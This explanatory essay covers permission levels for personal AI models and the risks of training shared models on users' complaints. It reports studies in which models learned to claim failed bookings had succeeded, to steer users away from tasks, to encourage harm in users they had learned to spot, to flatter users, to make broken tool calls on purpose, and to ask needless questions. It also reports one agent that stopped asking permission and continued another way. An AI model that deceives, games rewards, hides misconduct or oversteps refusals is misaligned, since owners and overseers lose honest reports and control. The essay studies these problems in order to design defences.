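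The harness should attach each level to a class of action, but an "always allow" button can make that class much larger than the owner intends. Suppose the assistant asks to text the plumber that Tuesday at 10 is fine, and she taps "always allow". She probably means routine confirmations to this plumber. If the harness stores the permission for the whole messaging tool, it has also allowed the next text to Anna. The button's label should therefore state how long the permission lasts and what it covers, such as "appointment confirmations to this plumber". Salerno and colleagues note that some coding agents already distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for the session or longer.

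A "never" rule also may not block everything it is meant to forbid. In the permission-policy experiment, a model sorted tools into categories by their names and descriptions so that an owner's rules could apply to them. In tests, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others, so an owner who forbids spending would still need a spending limit on the card.

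### Lowering and raising the level

After a rebuke, the assistant should lower its level of permission only for the kind of action the rebuke concerns. In the dinner example, it should move sending messages in the owner's name from "just do it" to "ask". "Never" is appropriate if she says so, or if the harm is large and she approves requests without reading them.

When the owner turns down a request, the assistant also has to know how much she has refused. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees denied a coding agent several requests, and it stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. Similarly, an assistant told not to text Anna might ask the restaurant to move the booking and notify her. A prompt could offer two refusals, "Don't send this text" and "Don't move the dinner at all". If the owner just says "no", the assistant should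 assume she means the second until she says otherwise.

Raising the level takes more evidence. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another yes after *n* approvals and no refusals as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming that every approval rate was equally likely at the start. By this rule, eight approvals in a row reach the bar of 0.90 for a mildly harmful mistake, while the bar of 0.983 takes 58.

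These counts are minimums because they are enough only if each approval was a deliberate decision. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and they advise against treating them as a lasting preference. An owner who sometimes edits or rejects a draft is evidently reading them, but one who approves everything within a second may not be. More of those quick approvals add almost no evidence of what the owner wants.

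The assistant should therefore use the record only to decide when to ask for more freedom. It should ask to move up one step, for a narrower class of actions than the one the owner restricted. It should wait much longer before asking about family than about dentist's appointments. If it texts the owner's relatives three times a month, 58 approvals would take more than a year and a half, and by then she will probably have told it what she wants.

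## Training models on users' complaints

A developer can also gather rebukes from many owners and use them to train the model that all their assistants share.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which slightly changes the numbers that make it up. In one form, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and the developer's system gives each one a score, called a reward, which can come from users' complaints. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

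An owner can read, narrow or delete a stored rule such as "Don't write to people as me without asking". She can't inspect or withdraw a complaint once a model has been trained on it, because its effect is spread across the model's weights as tiny changes, mixed with the effects of everyone else's complaints.

### How a complaint becomes a score

Unlike a thumbs-down, an angry message has to be converted into a score. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple keyword method in which words such as "incorrect" and "redo" count as −1, while "thanks" and "continue" count for up to +1. The system uses these scores to update a separate profile for each user, but a developer could use similar scores to train a shared model.

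Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model interpret the message. They compare how probable the model finds each token of its original reply before and after it reads what the user wrote next:

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = log [ *π*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *o*, *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>) / *π*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>) ]

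Here *π* is the probability the model assigns, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is a token of the reply, *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub> is the part of the reply before it, *x* is the conversation so far and *o* is the user's next message. Training makes a token more likely if *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is positive and less likely if *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is negative. In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in its context, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them.

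Both methods connect the complaint to the reply just before it, which can be a serious mistake with an assistant that acts. Suppose the assistant texts Anna at 2:12, reports this to its owner at 2:30, and gets an angry message at 2:31. The reply just before the complaint is the report, so training could discourage honest reporting without discouraging the unwanted text. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) acknowledges a similar limitation, since users sometimes object to an earlier reply, not the latest one.

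### Why fewer complaints need not mean better conduct

Even if every complaint reached the right action, counting complaints would be a poor way to measure conduct. The number of complaints is a product of three things:

complaints = unwanted actions × share that owners notice × share of those that they complain about

Halving any of the three also halves the complaints, but only halving the first makes the assistant behave better. The table compares five versions of a model, all starting from the same assumed baseline of 20 unwanted actions and 80 useful jobs that the assistant normally does unasked over the same period.

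| Version | Unwanted actions | Noticed | Complaints | Useful jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Halves its unwanted actions | 10 | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| Acts as before, but owners notice only a tenth | 20 | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Acts as before, but soothes nine in ten owners who notice | 20 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| Stops helping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward only counts complaints, the version that behaves better ranks fourth out of five. The model doesn't have to plan any of this. Its replies vary by chance, and if vaguer reports lead to fewer complaints, training makes them more common.

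Giving credit for useful work solves only one of these problems. Suppose the developer gives one point for each useful job and subtracts five for each complaint. The version that stops helping scores 0, and the improved version scores 55. But the version whose actions owners rarely notice scores 70, and the one that soothes owners scores 75.

### Models that learned to hide failures

The clearest demonstration of hiding comes from an older experiment with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the tool calls and tended to give a bad rating when told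 about the error.

After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea. The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Penalising only the misconduct people notice can teach a model to hide it.

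In another setting, simulated users discussed problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Only 2% of them were written to reward the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

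The simulated users were built to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what models can learn from this kind of reward, but not how often they would learn it from real people. However, harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to one small model.

### Models that learned to please

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

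The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to memory and to how the model used fresh data may also have contributed, and OpenAI's early assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI in effect used users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because the users had responded well.

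Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both views can be right, because a thumbs-down can reliably point to a problem even if training a model to avoid thumbs-downs is dangerous.

Later evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received thumbs-up ratings more often than usual. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Such cases were very rare, and the comparison can't show that the risky content caused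 the higher ratings. But a user can like a message when rating it and later regret sending it.

### Models that learned to hold back

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. The second result makes the first more convincing, because an edit that users keep is at least some evidence of useful work.

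Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The training system originally discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid the penalty on tasks it was likely to fail by making a broken call on purpose. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

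A real product began to resemble the version in the table that stops helping, but its developers caught the problem early. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model was trained on tasks with a simulated user, some of which required it to ask follow-up questions. It began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations too. The developers reduced the problem by adding penalties for padding, such as needless questions, and for withholding content, such as asking for clarification when it should have answered. Developers who want assistants to ask permission more often could run into the same problem. For example, training on a complaint about an unrequested text could teach a model to ask unnecessary questions about receipts.

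### Whether chat logs contain a usable lesson

These cases concern bad incentives, but complaints can also be too noisy to teach much. Liu and colleagues studied two large collections of chatbot conversations. They labelled the feedback in 108 conversations by hand and had GPT-4o-mini look for it in the same ones. The model found only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback, and 61% of the messages it identified as feedback were correct. They also found that praise was a poor guide, because some users praised a chatbot for complying with inappropriate requests.

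They then trained two small models on 20,000 conversations for each method. In one method, they encouraged replies that had drawn praise and discouraged those that had drawn criticism. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote better answers to requests that had led to a complaint, with or without seeing the complaint. The table gives the results for WildChat, one of the two collections. MT-Bench has short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer and harder ones from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

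| Training | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and criticism as scores | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint to GPT-4o-mini led to better results on the short questions, though much of the improvement came from learning from a stronger model. Results on the hard questions got worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model less careful with clear instructions. That would be a bad trade for a personal assistant.

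Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that users' complaints are useful and that the usual way of measuring their effect is flawed. They planted errors in correct answers and asked models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error 86.3% of the time without feedback and 95.6% of the time when the feedback explained what to change. In a smaller test, saying only that something was wrong raised its rate to 89.7%, so even a vague rebuke can help.

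They then picked out the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the error. A stronger model, acting as judge, preferred that answer just 54.6% of the time. It tended to reward improvements in style and miss the correction. A developer who relies on such a judge could therefore discard training that had worked. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the feedback only to revise answers, not to train a model.

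Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on follow-up messages from 14,000 WildChat conversations, and most test scores rose slightly or stayed the same. Qwen3-8B went from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions, although Qwen3-4B did slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding questions. So ordinary follow-ups can improve a model if the training method uses them well. But these conversations were about text the user could read. If an assistant falsely reports that a booking succeeded and its owner thanks it, training on her thanks won't teach the model that the report was false.

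### Judging the action instead of the mood

The most promising remedy is to base the reward on the assistant's log. Developers can still use complaints to decide where to look, but a reviewer or another model then checks whether the owner had authorised what the assistant did.

Suppose the developer still gives each of the five versions in the table one point per useful job but now subtracts five for each unwanted action in the log. The improved version scores 30, the one that stops helping scores 0, and the other three score −20. Even if the checker misses half the unwanted actions at random, the improved version comes first.

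Too large a penalty can favor a model that does nothing. At ten points per unwanted action, with a checker that misses nothing, the improved version would score −20, lower than the version that does nothing. To catch this, developers would have to track how much useful work the model still does, as Cursor did.

The model must also be unable to influence the checker's mistakes. If an assistant can write actions in a way that the checker tends to miss, training again rewards hiding them. A log shows that a text went to Anna, but not whether the owner, Anna's sister, would have welcomed it. To judge that, the checker still needs the owner's instructions or her verdict.

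### Asking for a verdict later

In its first statement on GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on the company's community forum). An obvious remedy is to ask users again once they know how things turned out.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. One version was trained on ratings given immediately after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown the outcome of the purchase. A language model gave both sets of ratings. Then 200 people used the chatbots to find products that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

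| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were about the same. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the other truthfully said that none of the options did.

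This strongly supports waiting, but the researchers told buyers what they needed to know. An owner who never hears about the text to Anna will be just as content a week later, so the assistant's developer would have to show her the relevant log entries when asking for her verdict. Waiting can also worsen outcome bias. The owner whose train was unusually late would still condemn a sensible choice, unless the developer reminded her what information the assistant had when it booked.

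### Rewarding accurate reports

The booking assistant lied because its honest reports received lower ratings. A developer can reverse that incentive by checking each report against the log and rewarding accuracy, whether or not users like the news.

Whether training favours honest reports depends on how unwanted actions are penalised. Suppose the assistant loses five points for an unwanted action only if it admits the action or the owner notices it, and owners notice half of such actions. It loses five points by admitting the action and 2.5 on average by hiding it, so training favours hiding. If it instead loses five points whenever the action appears in the log, and another five for leaving it out of the report, it loses five with an honest report and ten with a false one.

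Simply rewarding confessions could teach the model to overstep and then confess, or to confess to things it never did, which chatbots already do rather easily. The developer should therefore keep the penalty for the action separate from the score for the report, and mark down reports that invent offences as well as those that omit them. The booking experiment shows the danger of the wrong incentive, but it didn't test this remedy.

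### Keeping personal preferences personal

Some complaints reflect one person's taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That is useful to know about this user, but the model shouldn't give everyone vegan recipes. When the researchers used a model to sort real feedback, it classified only 47.9% as something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. A person who checked 165 of these classifications agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3%, and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

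In the dinner example, "stay out of my family's plans" belongs in the owner's memory file, since another owner may want that kind of help. "Report what you sent, and to whom" could reasonably go into shared training. "Don't write to people as me without asking" is harder to place, but a developer might make it the default for new owners and let each of them relax it.

Moving preferences out of shared training doesn't remove the incentive to please users. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separately trained model, because it could learn that person's weaknesses. Storing preferences in a readable file is safer, since the owner can at least see what it contains.

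### Having people review a sample

People can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers did, but their doubts must be able to stop a release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics look good.

The sample also has to be large enough to catch rare problems. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, the chance of finding at least one of them among *n* randomly chosen users is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is 45% for 30 users and 87% for 100. To reach 95%, reviewers need about 150 users, or about 3,000 if the problem affects one user in 1,000. Reviewers should also include conversations without complaints, because users wouldn't complain about misbehavior that the model had successfully hidden from them.

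A reviewer may not recognise a bad conversation even when one is picked out for review. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found it too hard for people to compare long answers reliably across many subjects. Reviewing an assistant's actions may be easier in one respect, because a person can fairly quickly check the messages it sent against its instructions.

### When a private outburst becomes data

A user who shouts at her assistant is trying to stop it, and has probably not considered that a developer might study her words. WildChat's contributors received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversation logs. That is a clearer agreement than a line in the terms of service, which the user may have accepted months earlier.

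Giving feedback can also affect how long a company keeps a conversation. Anthropic kept rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used them to study changes over a year. Someone who presses thumbs-down to show annoyance may not expect the conversation to be kept longer.

Personal assistants make the problem worse because their logs contain information about other people. The record of the dinner includes Anna's name, her sister's work plans and a family arrangement, none of which Anna agreed to share. Liu and colleagues warn that training on conversations can leak private information. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which argues for learning from real conversations, also calls for personalisation methods that protect privacy. Deleting the record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

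This conflicts with the best remedy, because checking an action against the log requires far more private material than counting complaints. A developer could run the check on the owner's computer and collect only the result, such as "sent an unrequested message to another person; reported it accurately". That would protect Anna but leave human reviewers little to verify.

Consent should be requested separately, after the repair and once the owner has calmed down. The request should show her exactly what would leave her computer, with names removed, and refusing should have no negative consequences for her. If few owners agree, the developer will be learning from an unusual minority. It can partly make up for the missing data with staged tasks like those of Zhang and colleagues, which don't involve anyone's real family.
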